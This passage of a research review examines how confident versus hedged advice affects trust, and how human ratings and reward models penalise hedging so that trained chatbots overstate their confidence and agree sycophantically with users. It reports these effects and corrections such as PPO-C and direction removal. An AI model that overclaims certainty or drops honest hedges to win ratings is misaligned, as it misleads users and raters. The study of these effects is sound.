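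The researchers measured influence by how far participants moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 160 pounds, hears 180 and settles on 174 has moved 14 of a possible 20 pounds, which gives a score of 0.70. Participants also rated their advisor's credibility, including how much they trusted the advisor. The second study included a group with the same free feedback, and its ratings followed the same order.

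| Advisor | Credibility, Study 1 | Credibility, Study 2 with free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Cautious and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Cautious and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

When an advisor was wrong, sounding confident lowered their credibility rating by about 0.6 points in both studies. When an advisor was right, it raised the rating by 0.33 points in the first study and 0.14 in the second, where the difference was not statistically significant. As a rough estimate, sounding confident raises credibility only for advisors who are right more than about 65% of the time on the first study's figures, or 81% on the second's. This assumes that the ratings of an advisor who is sometimes right fall proportionately between those of advisors who are always wrong and always right.

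Influence followed a different pattern. In the first study, accurate advisors scored 0.84 for influence and inaccurate ones 0.54, and confidence made no significant difference to either score. Free feedback therefore removed the advantage of overconfidence, but it didn't make people follow overconfident advisors any less than cautious ones with the same record. The inaccurate advisors' score is also surprisingly high. It means that people moved more than halfway towards an advisor's next answer after seeing five badly wrong ones in a row, perhaps because they believed that the advisor had a better photograph.

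The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, also varied the feedback. One group received it free, another received none, and a third could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket. That was a high price, since a perfect estimate earned only two tickets.

| Feedback on accuracy | Influence of confident advisors | Influence of cautious advisors | Accurate compared with inaccurate advisors |
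|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 and 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 and 0.79 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | No significant difference |

When feedback was free, advisors' influence depended on their accuracy, and the small difference in influence between confident and cautious advisors was not statistically significant. Without feedback, people could not tell good advisors from bad ones, and they adopted a confident advisor's advice almost completely. When feedback was for sale, most people did not buy it, and confidence again made advice more persuasive.

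Confidence also discouraged people from checking. Participants with a cautious advisor bought feedback on an average of 1.58 out of five answers (32%), compared with 0.63 (13%) for those with a confident one. If both advisors were wrong 30% of the time, buyers would catch an error in about 9% of the cautious advisor's answers and about 4% of the confident advisor's. A confident advisor can therefore keep a good reputation partly because fewer people look for mistakes.

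Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisors scored 0.83 for influence and cautious ones 0.42. Among those who bought it at least once, the scores were 0.67 and 0.68. Sah and colleagues warn that people chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison between free feedback and none doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random.

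People's ratings of their advisors did not always match their behaviour. When feedback was for sale, confidence made advice more persuasive but had no significant effect on credibility ratings. A company that surveyed its users might therefore wrongly conclude that they did not care how certain its product sounded.

### Why feedback failed in the stock experiments

Price and Stone's students also received feedback on how the stocks performed, but their preference persisted. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students had less reason to pay attention, since they made no forecasts and apparently earned nothing for choosing well.

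The yes-or-no outcomes may also have misled them. Suppose a stock has a 65% chance of rising, and one advisor says 65% while the other says 80%. The overconfident advisor is closer whenever the stock rises, so someone who compares the advisors one stock at a time will usually see that the overconfident one was closer. But the overconfident advisor's expected Brier score is worse, at 0.25 against 0.2275, because the penalty for being wrong is much larger at 80% than at 65%.

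A third possibility is that the overconfidence was too slight to notice. The overconfident advisor's estimates were only 15 points more extreme than the other's, and both advisors were right about 18 of the 24 stocks. With so few stocks, luck alone typically moves the success rate by about nine points. Overconfidence was much easier to detect in Sah and colleagues' study, where the overconfident advisor claimed 95% confidence and was never right.

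### Deliberate exaggeration, and doubt that sells

Some advisors overstate their confidence on purpose. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*, cite work by Van Zant and others suggesting that people make overconfident statements partly because they want to make a good impression. Other advisors may believe what they say. Moore and Bazerman report the argument that sincere overconfidence is more convincing, because people who are faking might waver. A chatbot's written answer doesn't show this wavering, so a developer can raise its stated confidence without changing its internal confidence.

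Exaggeration might be the wrong strategy, however, because buyers don't object to every expression of doubt. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who judged confident advisors more favourably than advisors who said they were "not sure", but did not dislike advisors who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. When participants chose between two advisors, most picked the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

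The 2023 paper tested whether people act on such advice. In 12 studies, 17,615 people made predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human advisor. Some saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people who saw the range were at least slightly more likely to follow the forecast, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

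This seems to contradict Radzevick and Moore, whose buyers preferred advisors with narrower spreads. One difference is that their buyers could not see the estimates, so they could learn from a wide spread only that the advisor was unsure. Gaertig and Simmons's participants saw the same best guess with or without a range, and when there was a range, they could use it to judge whether their own prediction was reasonable. Most of these participants were also choosing between the forecast and their own guess, so the forecaster could not lose them to a more confident competitor.

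Buyers also differ in how they interpret confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people who score low on a test of reflective thinking take high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tend to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation suggests that certainty is justified. Advisors who made several predictions could also seem more expert by being less confident on average and varying their confidence more between predictions. A calibrated chatbot would do this naturally, since it is more accurate on some subjects than others.

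### Which uses of AI resemble each condition

Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to hurt weather forecasters, whose records are easy to check, and to help management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague or too distant to test. The same distinction applies to AI, but it depends more on how a product is used than on which product it is, because a single chatbot may make claims of all these kinds.

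Code that a programmer runs is close to the free condition. If it crashes, the programmer learns of the error in seconds, and a chatbot that promised working code loses credibility. But code can do everything the programmer asks and still contain a security hole, and running it gives the programmer no feedback on errors of that kind.

Medical advice that the user never checks corresponds to the no-feedback condition, as does a translation into a language the user can't read. Many complaints clear up without treatment, so a person who follows bad medical advice and recovers may even credit the chatbot. The experiments suggest that in both cases a confident answer will persuade people whether or not it is right.

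Many professional uses of chatbots resemble the condition in which people had to buy feedback. A lawyer can look up every case that a chatbot cites, and a manager can read the report that it summarised, but checking takes up the time that the chatbot was supposed to save. In these uses, a confident tone could help a chatbot compete by making its answers more persuasive and making users less likely to check them. People may not treat software as they treat human advisors, so their responses to confident and hedged chatbot answers need separate tests.

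The experiments may understate how much people check when an error would be expensive. Sah and colleagues offered one $100 prize for every 20 participants in their first study, or about $5 each on average, but a hospital or bank has far more to lose. Nearly all their participants were students, who may not behave like professional buyers. Each participant also learned about an advisor without hearing from other participants, whereas customers of AI companies can read about other people's bad experiences.

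Short games could also make overconfidence look easier to detect than it is. Five rounds were enough to expose an advisor who claimed 95% confidence and was always wrong, but chatbots are usually right and exaggerate by less. Michael and colleagues' models were right 79% of the time and overconfident by only nine percentage points on average. If a user checks n answers from such a model, the observed accuracy typically differs from the true accuracy by about √(0.79 × 0.21 / n) by chance. The nine-point gap is twice as large as that only when n reaches about 80, so even a user who is told whether each answer is right would have to keep count over about 80 answers to be reasonably sure that the model was overconfident.

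## How human ratings and reward models treat expressed uncertainty

Much like Sah and colleagues' participants without feedback, people who rate chatbot answers choose between them and seldom learn which was right. Their choices matter more than a customer's because developers use them to train the next chatbot. Most ratings come from paid annotators and volunteers, though some companies also use thumbs-up clicks from users of live products. If raters score answers that express doubt even slightly lower, training can remove almost all expressed doubt.

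### How training amplifies a small preference

Training a reward model means adjusting its scores, R, to minimise this loss over many pairs of answers:

L = −E[log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r))]

Here x is the question, y_c is the answer the rater chose, y_r is the one the rater rejected, and E is an average over the pairs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that a rater prefers the first. The loss is smallest when these probabilities match how often raters choose one kind of answer over another. If raters choose a plain answer over a hedged version of it 55% of the time, the loss is smallest when the plain version scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

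The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the relation between scores and behaviour for chatbots that learn directly from the pairs:

R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

In this formula π₀ and π are the chances that the chatbot gives answer y before and after training, and β is the strength of the penalty. The relation also holds for a chatbot fully trained against a reward model, apart from a constant for each question that cancels when two answers are compared. Putting the gap of 0.20 into it gives

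π(plain)/π(hedged) = π₀(plain)/π₀(hedged) × (0.55/0.45)^(1/β)

The exponent amplifies the effect. With β at 0.1, a common setting, full training is equivalent to ten rounds of the market-share equation, with plain answers gaining on hedged ones by a factor of 1.22 each round. The table shows how often a chatbot that originally hedged half its answers would still hedge after this training.

| Raters choose the plain version | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
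|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 49% | 40% | 31% |
| 55% of the time | 45% | 12% | 2% |
| 60% of the time | 40% | 2% | 0.03% |

Developers usually stop before training has gone this far, so real shifts should be smaller. Training also amplifies raters' preference for correct answers, and by more if that preference is stronger. But a chatbot can immediately drop "I think" from every answer, while becoming more accurate takes more than a change of wording. Training also removes justified hedges along with needless ones unless the reward model distinguishes between them.

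### What raters miss and what they mark down

The first evidence about raters came from models now several generations old. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had chatbots summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the chatbots hidden instructions to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

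The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers' own checks found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

One reason may be that raters let their general impression of an answer affect how they judge its specific qualities. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also judged it less factually accurate. An answer whose timid tone makes a poor impression could also be judged less accurate.

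A separate group scored the overall quality of the answers, and their scores correlated with ratings of assertiveness at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say the cause could run in either direction, and some of the cautious answers really were worse. When asked how to make sloe gin, one chatbot said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, though the researchers excluded refusals when comparing error rates.

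In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same bias in four public preference datasets used to train a reward model. They searched the texts for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" and hedges such as "maybe".

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Emphatic | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedged | 4.47% | 5.02% |

In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 8% less often than emphatic texts and 9% less often than plain ones. The preference for plain texts still favours confidence, because readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic answers.

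The bias against hedging is small, with hedged texts chosen about 47% of the time. If this reflected a dislike of the hedge itself, full training with β at 0.1 would cut the share of hedged answers from half to about a quarter. The models that Zhou and colleagues examined changed in this direction. Early GPT and Llama 2 models produced more hedges than emphatic phrases before training on human preferences, and the reverse after it.

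Zhou and colleagues also gave the reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The preference data don't suggest so strong a dislike of hedging, so either the reward model's scores exaggerated the preferences in the data or the model handled unfinished answers badly.

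### Random confidence scores and two corrections

Leng and colleagues ran a cleaner test of reward models. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set in which one answer in each pair is better, and added a line stating a confidence level from 0 to 10. They picked the number at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so it carried no information about quality. When the same answer appeared with a high and a low number, the models consistently preferred the version with the high number, even if the answer was the worse of its pair. The models also chose the worse answer much more often when it had a high number and the better answer had a low one.

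The preference for high confidence is a fault only when the answer is bad, because it is reasonable to prefer high confidence on a good answer. The preference may also have been partly a response to the numbers themselves, since preference data rarely include confidence scores and a reward model could treat "Confidence: 9" as a high mark for the answer.

The researchers tried two corrections. Both modify PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on answers with random high (h) and low (l) confidence scores, using the loss

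L = −E[log σ(R(y_c, h) − R(y_c, l)) + log σ(R(y_r, l) − R(y_r, h))]

The first term trains the model to favor high confidence on answers that raters chose, and the second trains it to favor low confidence on answers they rejected.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during the chatbot's training. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores what is left as r̂, and compares this with a running average of recent scores, r̄. The chatbot's reward is then

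r = r̂ + w(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Leng and colleagues set w to 2, which simplifies the formula to r − r̄ = 2s(r̂ − r̄). Stated confidence therefore works like the stake in a bet. A chatbot that states zero confidence gets the average reward whatever it answers, and one that states full confidence doubles its gain or loss.

Under PPO-C, a chatbot that expects its answer to score above average gets the most reward by stating 100% confidence, and one that expects to score below average gets the most by stating 0%. PPO-C therefore discourages confidence in bad answers but doesn't reward a chatbot for honestly stating 70%. That would require a reward based on a proper scoring rule. Both corrections also use raters' approval as a substitute for truth, so they don't correct for errors that raters missed because the answer sounded assertive.

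The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, when it answered without reasoning first. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: calibration error | Accuracy | TruthfulQA: calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.21 | 71.8% | 0.46 | 41.1% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.17 | 76.4% | 0.43 | 46.5% |
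| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.22 | 77.5% | 0.55 | 44.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.12 | 77.1% | 0.40 | 47.0% |
| PPO-C | 0.05 | 77.0% | 0.35 | 44.6% |

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but it reduced this model's calibration error on four of the six question sets, partly because accuracy rose. The third row is better evidence that the reward model's bias reaches the chatbot. In that condition, a quarter of the single-turn training questions included a request for the chatbot to state its confidence, and the uncorrected reward model scored the replies. On five of the six sets, calibration error was higher after reinforcement learning than before it.

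The corrections reduced overconfidence but did little to improve how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures this as the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 being chance. On CommonsenseQA, it was 0.58 whether the model was trained with ordinary PPO or PPO-C, so PPO-C seems to have improved calibration mainly by lowering confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

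A competing developer would also care whether the corrections make a chatbot less appealing. Any loss on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, was small and inconsistent. Llama 3 8B scored 14.6 after ordinary PPO, 14.1 after PPO-M and 13.7 after PPO-C, while Mistral 7B scored 10.5, 9.9 and 11.4 respectively.

### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models still penalise hedging, and a wrong answer stated flatly can now beat a right answer with a hedge. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They gave each model right and wrong answers, either stated flatly or preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model, they argue, should rank the four versions in this order:

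R(right) ≥ R(right, hedged) ≥ R(wrong, hedged) ≥ R(wrong)

Every model was less accurate at picking the right answer over a wrong one when the right answer was hedged. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The oldest model, which Zhou and colleagues had also tested, had the smallest drop, at 9.4 points. When given complete answers, it scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones 61% to 73% of the time, which suggests that its extreme scores in the earlier test came from scoring fragments instead of complete answers.

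Fein and colleagues repaired the models without retraining them. Before a reward model computes a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over flat ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, that stands for hedging. They then removed some or all of it from every answer:

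h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α to 1 removes everything along that direction, so the direction no longer affects the score. The table shows the effect on the leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, for school maths and for MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

| The model prefers | Maths, before | Maths, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged right answer to flat wrong answer | 26.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 73.0% |
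| Hedged wrong answer to flat wrong answer | 0.7% | 60.2% | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| Flat right answer to hedged right answer, when it can identify the right answer | 100.0% | 59.9% | 99.7% | 65.4% |
| Flat right answer to hedged right answer, when it can't | 100.0% | 50.8% | 98.6% | 33.7% |

Before the repair, this model preferred unhedged answers almost regardless of whether it could identify the correct one. Afterwards, its preference depended partly on whether it could, most clearly on MMLU. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, averaged across the five models, stayed at 70.1%.

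Removing a direction can also discard useful information. In a second test, Fein and colleagues attached low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well each reward model's preferred level tracked correctness. Fully removing the corresponding directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the leaderboard's top model, which did better with partial removal (α = 0.5). Fein and colleagues did not train chatbots against the repaired reward models, so it is unknown how much the repair would change a chatbot's tone.

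The same method failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models gave higher scores to agreement in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they could otherwise identify the right answer. But removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. The preference for confidence in reward models therefore seems easier to isolate than the preference for sycophancy, and a developer could fix one without the other.

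Even a reward model that followed the ideal ordering could encourage overclaiming, because the ordering doesn't determine how far apart the scores are. Suppose a confident tone adds a to the score of a right answer and subtracts b from the score of a wrong one. A chatbot with probability q of being right then gains on average from a confident tone whenever q exceeds b/(a + b). If a and b are equal, it maximizes its expected score by sounding certain about every answer it thinks is more likely right than wrong.

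### Votes in the Chatbot Arena

In the Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a well-known ranking. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed 10,000 of these comparisons from June to August 2024. An AI annotator judged which of the two answers showed more of each of 40 traits, or whether the trait was irrelevant. The researchers then calculated a "strength" for each trait:

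strength = relevance × (2 × agreement − 1)

Relevance is the share of comparisons in which one answer showed more of the trait, and agreement is how often voters chose that answer. Strength is that answer's wins minus its losses, as a share of all comparisons. For example, one answer admitted more uncertainty than the other in 27 of every 100 comparisons. The answer admitting more uncertainty won about 11 of those and lost about 16, which gives a strength of −0.05.

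| Trait | Relevance | Voters chose the answer with more of it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 |
| Length | 96% | 58% | 0.16 |
| Factual correctness | 30% | 68% | 0.11 |
| Confident statements | 43% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Admitting limitations or uncertainty | 27% | 41% | −0.05 |

These effects are small on a scale from −1 to 1, and formatting and length mattered more than confidence. In two other collections of human ratings, the effects of confident statements were 0.06 and 0.10, while those of admitting uncertainty were 0.01 and −0.01. The dislike of such admissions may therefore be specific to the Arena's voters or questions.

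The measurement is also noisy. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time. Random labelling mistakes pull the estimated effect of confidence towards zero, so voters' real preference for it could be somewhat stronger than the estimate.

Competition for these votes has changed at least one product. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena that differed from the one it released to the public. Findeis and colleagues found that the Arena version was much wordier (strength 0.97) and much more enthusiastic (0.95) than the public one, but only slightly less likely to admit uncertainty (−0.03).

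There is weak evidence that later models sound more confident. When the researchers compared four successive Claude models with GPT-4o, the strength of confident statements rose from 0.00 for the first Claude model to 0.20 for the last. But factual correctness rose by almost as much, from 0.00 to 0.18, so the later models may have sounded more confident because they had better answers.

### Are hedged answers simply worse?

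The same explanation could account for much of how raters treat hedging. If hedged answers are usually poor, people who want good answers will tend to reject them even if they don't dislike doubt. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of nine chatbots, 53% of emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of hedged ones.

That difference in accuracy could produce a sizeable preference for emphatic answers. Suppose a rater always recognises a right answer, cares about nothing else, and chooses at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. Given one emphatic and one hedged answer with those accuracies, this rater would choose the emphatic one about 60% of the time, close to the 62% for confident answers in the Arena. The calculation assumes that the two answers' chances of being right are independent. But both answer the same question, and chatbots hedge more on hard questions, so the real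 effect of accuracy is probably smaller.

Some hedges are also uninformative. If a chatbot adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, the reader can't tell which ones to check and loses a little time on each. Findeis and colleagues found that more confident answers also tended to be longer, better structured and more factually correct, according to the AI annotator. The annotator may have mistaken confidence for correctness, but any of these traits could explain why raters preferred those answers.

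This explanation works better for raters than for reward models. Leng and colleagues and Fein and colleagues changed only the stated confidence, so differences in answer quality can't explain their results. Length is an unlikely explanation too. Fein and colleagues' hedge added seven words and lowered the four newer models' accuracy by 23 to 31 points, while adding about 300 words to correct maths solutions lowered it by 8 to 25 points.

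Raters may reasonably reject hedged answers because those answers are worse, but a reward model trained on their choices can learn to penalise the hedging itself. The chatbot can then raise its score by dropping the hedge without improving the answer.

To find out whether people dislike hedging itself, a study would need to show human raters the same answer with and without a hedge, as Fein and colleagues did with reward models. The two versions would have to match in length, formatting, detail and politeness, and the study would need enough answers known to be right and enough known to be wrong. It would also need to vary how informative the hedges were, with some raters seeing hedges mainly on wrong answers and others seeing them at random. Raters who dislike hedging itself would penalise hedges equally in both groups, while raters who only want good answers would stop penalising hedges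 that helped them spot mistakes.

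## How users respond to confident and hedged chatbot answers

Raters influence a chatbot during training, and users decide whether it stays in the market. A confident tone could affect whether users believe an answer, act on it, or choose the same chatbot next time. Researchers often treat all three as "trust", but someone can act on a confident answer, find it was wrong and switch to a rival. Only the decision to return or leave selects between chatbots, and researchers have studied it least of the three.

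### What readers infer from wording and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with the confidence readers inferred from the text. They showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right on only 50% to 55% of the multiple-choice questions, so a reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions can't explain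 why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty. Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence but didn't help them spot errors. Readers' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. A developer could therefore make a chatbot more convincing just by making its explanations longer.

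Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases readers were better at judging the model's accuracy, but their own answers did not improve, because most knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, readers who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A customer who judged a chatbot by results would therefore have had no reason to prefer one that hedged honestly. Such hedging should be more useful to people who can look things up or leave a question unanswered.

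### Acting on confident answers

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether people would rely on an AI or look up the answer themselves. They showed bilingual participants hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Each participant did half the task in English and half in French, German or Japanese. The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording.

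| Language | People relied on strong wording | GPT-4o was wrong when using it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The product estimates how often a user would rely on a wrong answer when the wording is strong. It assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers, which is reasonable here because participants never saw the answers themselves.

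GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, using weak wording 59% of the time. This may not protect Japanese speakers, who relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, probably because they hedge so routinely that a hedge is a weak sign of doubt. A developer who calibrates a chatbot's wording for English readers can't assume that a translation will have the same effect.

Numerical confidence can mislead people too. In an experiment described in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the people who worked with an overconfident AI noticed the overconfidence. People in this group followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people who worked with a well-calibrated AI.

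Hedges can help users while making the product less persuasive. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which an AI answered search questions, sometimes hedging in the first person. Users who saw the hedges answered more questions correctly, but they trusted the AI's answers less and were less inclined to act on them. The hedges were unrelated to whether the AI was right, so they probably helped by making people more careful in general.

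People also act on advice from systems they distrust. In the first of four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for answers the researchers had assigned. Depending on the student's group, it was right on all, half or none of the first four questions, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, it argued against the student's initial answer. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong, even though the latter group rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. The researchers had chosen a fifth question that each student was unsure about, which made persuasion easier.

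Without feedback, people followed a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time, so the accurate assistant had no advantage. Sah and colleagues' participants also failed to tell good human advisors from bad ones without feedback. However, *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports that people can learn to value a human advisor's calibration without feedback, by noticing how often confident advice agrees with their own judgement. This works only for people who know something about the subject, and many people consult chatbots because they don't.

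### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

A chatbot can make people more confident just by giving them an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in text, so the AI's advice was nearly always wrong.

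In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask an AI for advice. The other three experiments also tested incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
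|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no incentive | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, incentive | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no incentive | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, incentive | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no incentive | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, incentive | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When there was no incentive, people with AI gave less than half as many correct answers as people without it, so some must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. People with AI were also much more confident. In the second experiment, their average confidence without an incentive was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI.

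Incentives made people with AI more accurate, but most of the harm from using it remained. In the third experiment, people with AI and an incentive got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. The incentive also slightly reduced how often people asked for advice, from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in the second experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the third.

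These experiments tested the effect of having an AI answer available and did not vary the answer's wording, so they can't show whether "I'm not sure, but" would have restored people's caution. The AI never declined to answer, but the results suggest that a chatbot that always answers will leave its users more confident than one that sometimes declines, even if its answers are wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test advice that was usually right, which would have made answering more questions sensible.

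### On-screen confidence labels

One possible countermeasure is to show users how confident the system is. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of one right or wrong chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence accompanied by sources. Others showed sources alone or no indicator.

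Before people knew whether an answer was correct, showing them a high-confidence indicator instead of a low-confidence one raised its perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Whether the answer was actually correct had a similarly small effect.

After participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator had no significant effect on their trust, their overall impression of the chatbot, or their likelihood of using it. Correctness had a very large effect. Participants rated their likelihood of using the chatbot at 3.58 out of 5 if it had been right and 1.76 if it had been wrong.

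That last result is less informative about selection than it looks. Warren and colleagues compared types of indicator, averaging high and low confidence together within each type. If high confidence made people keener to return and low confidence made them less keen, the two effects could have cancelled out. The researchers did compare high and low confidence for changes in trust, which fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence indicators and 0.41 after low-confidence ones, averaged over right and wrong answers. Part of that difference probably arose because trust started higher when the indicator was high.

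People also disagree about what a confidence label means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to. Even a calibrated label could lead a user like her to check less. In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 American AI users, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

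How well labels work also depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment on a collaborative task in which researchers hedged exactly the AI messages that were wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct messages barely changed. When the system used its own uncertainty to decide where to hedge, 13 of the 42 messages it flagged were correct. Acceptance then fell by a similar amount for wrong and correct messages, and neither change was statistically significant.

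Competition also gives companies a reason to inflate confidence labels. A company that labels every answer "high confidence" gets the initial boost, and most users may not notice that the labels are inflated. Labels could discourage overclaiming if someone outside the company checked them against the system's accuracy, or if users regularly learned which answers were wrong.

### Whether users come back

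Satisfaction is a rough guide to whether people will return to a chatbot, and people tend to be dissatisfied when it admits ignorance. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 AI responses each. People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, but still found them more satisfying than refusals. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were twice as common.

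Refusing some questions also did not lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate. A system that declines when unsure should be more reliable when it does answer, but people in the experiment had little reason to think this one was, because its refusals were not concentrated on questions it would have got wrong.

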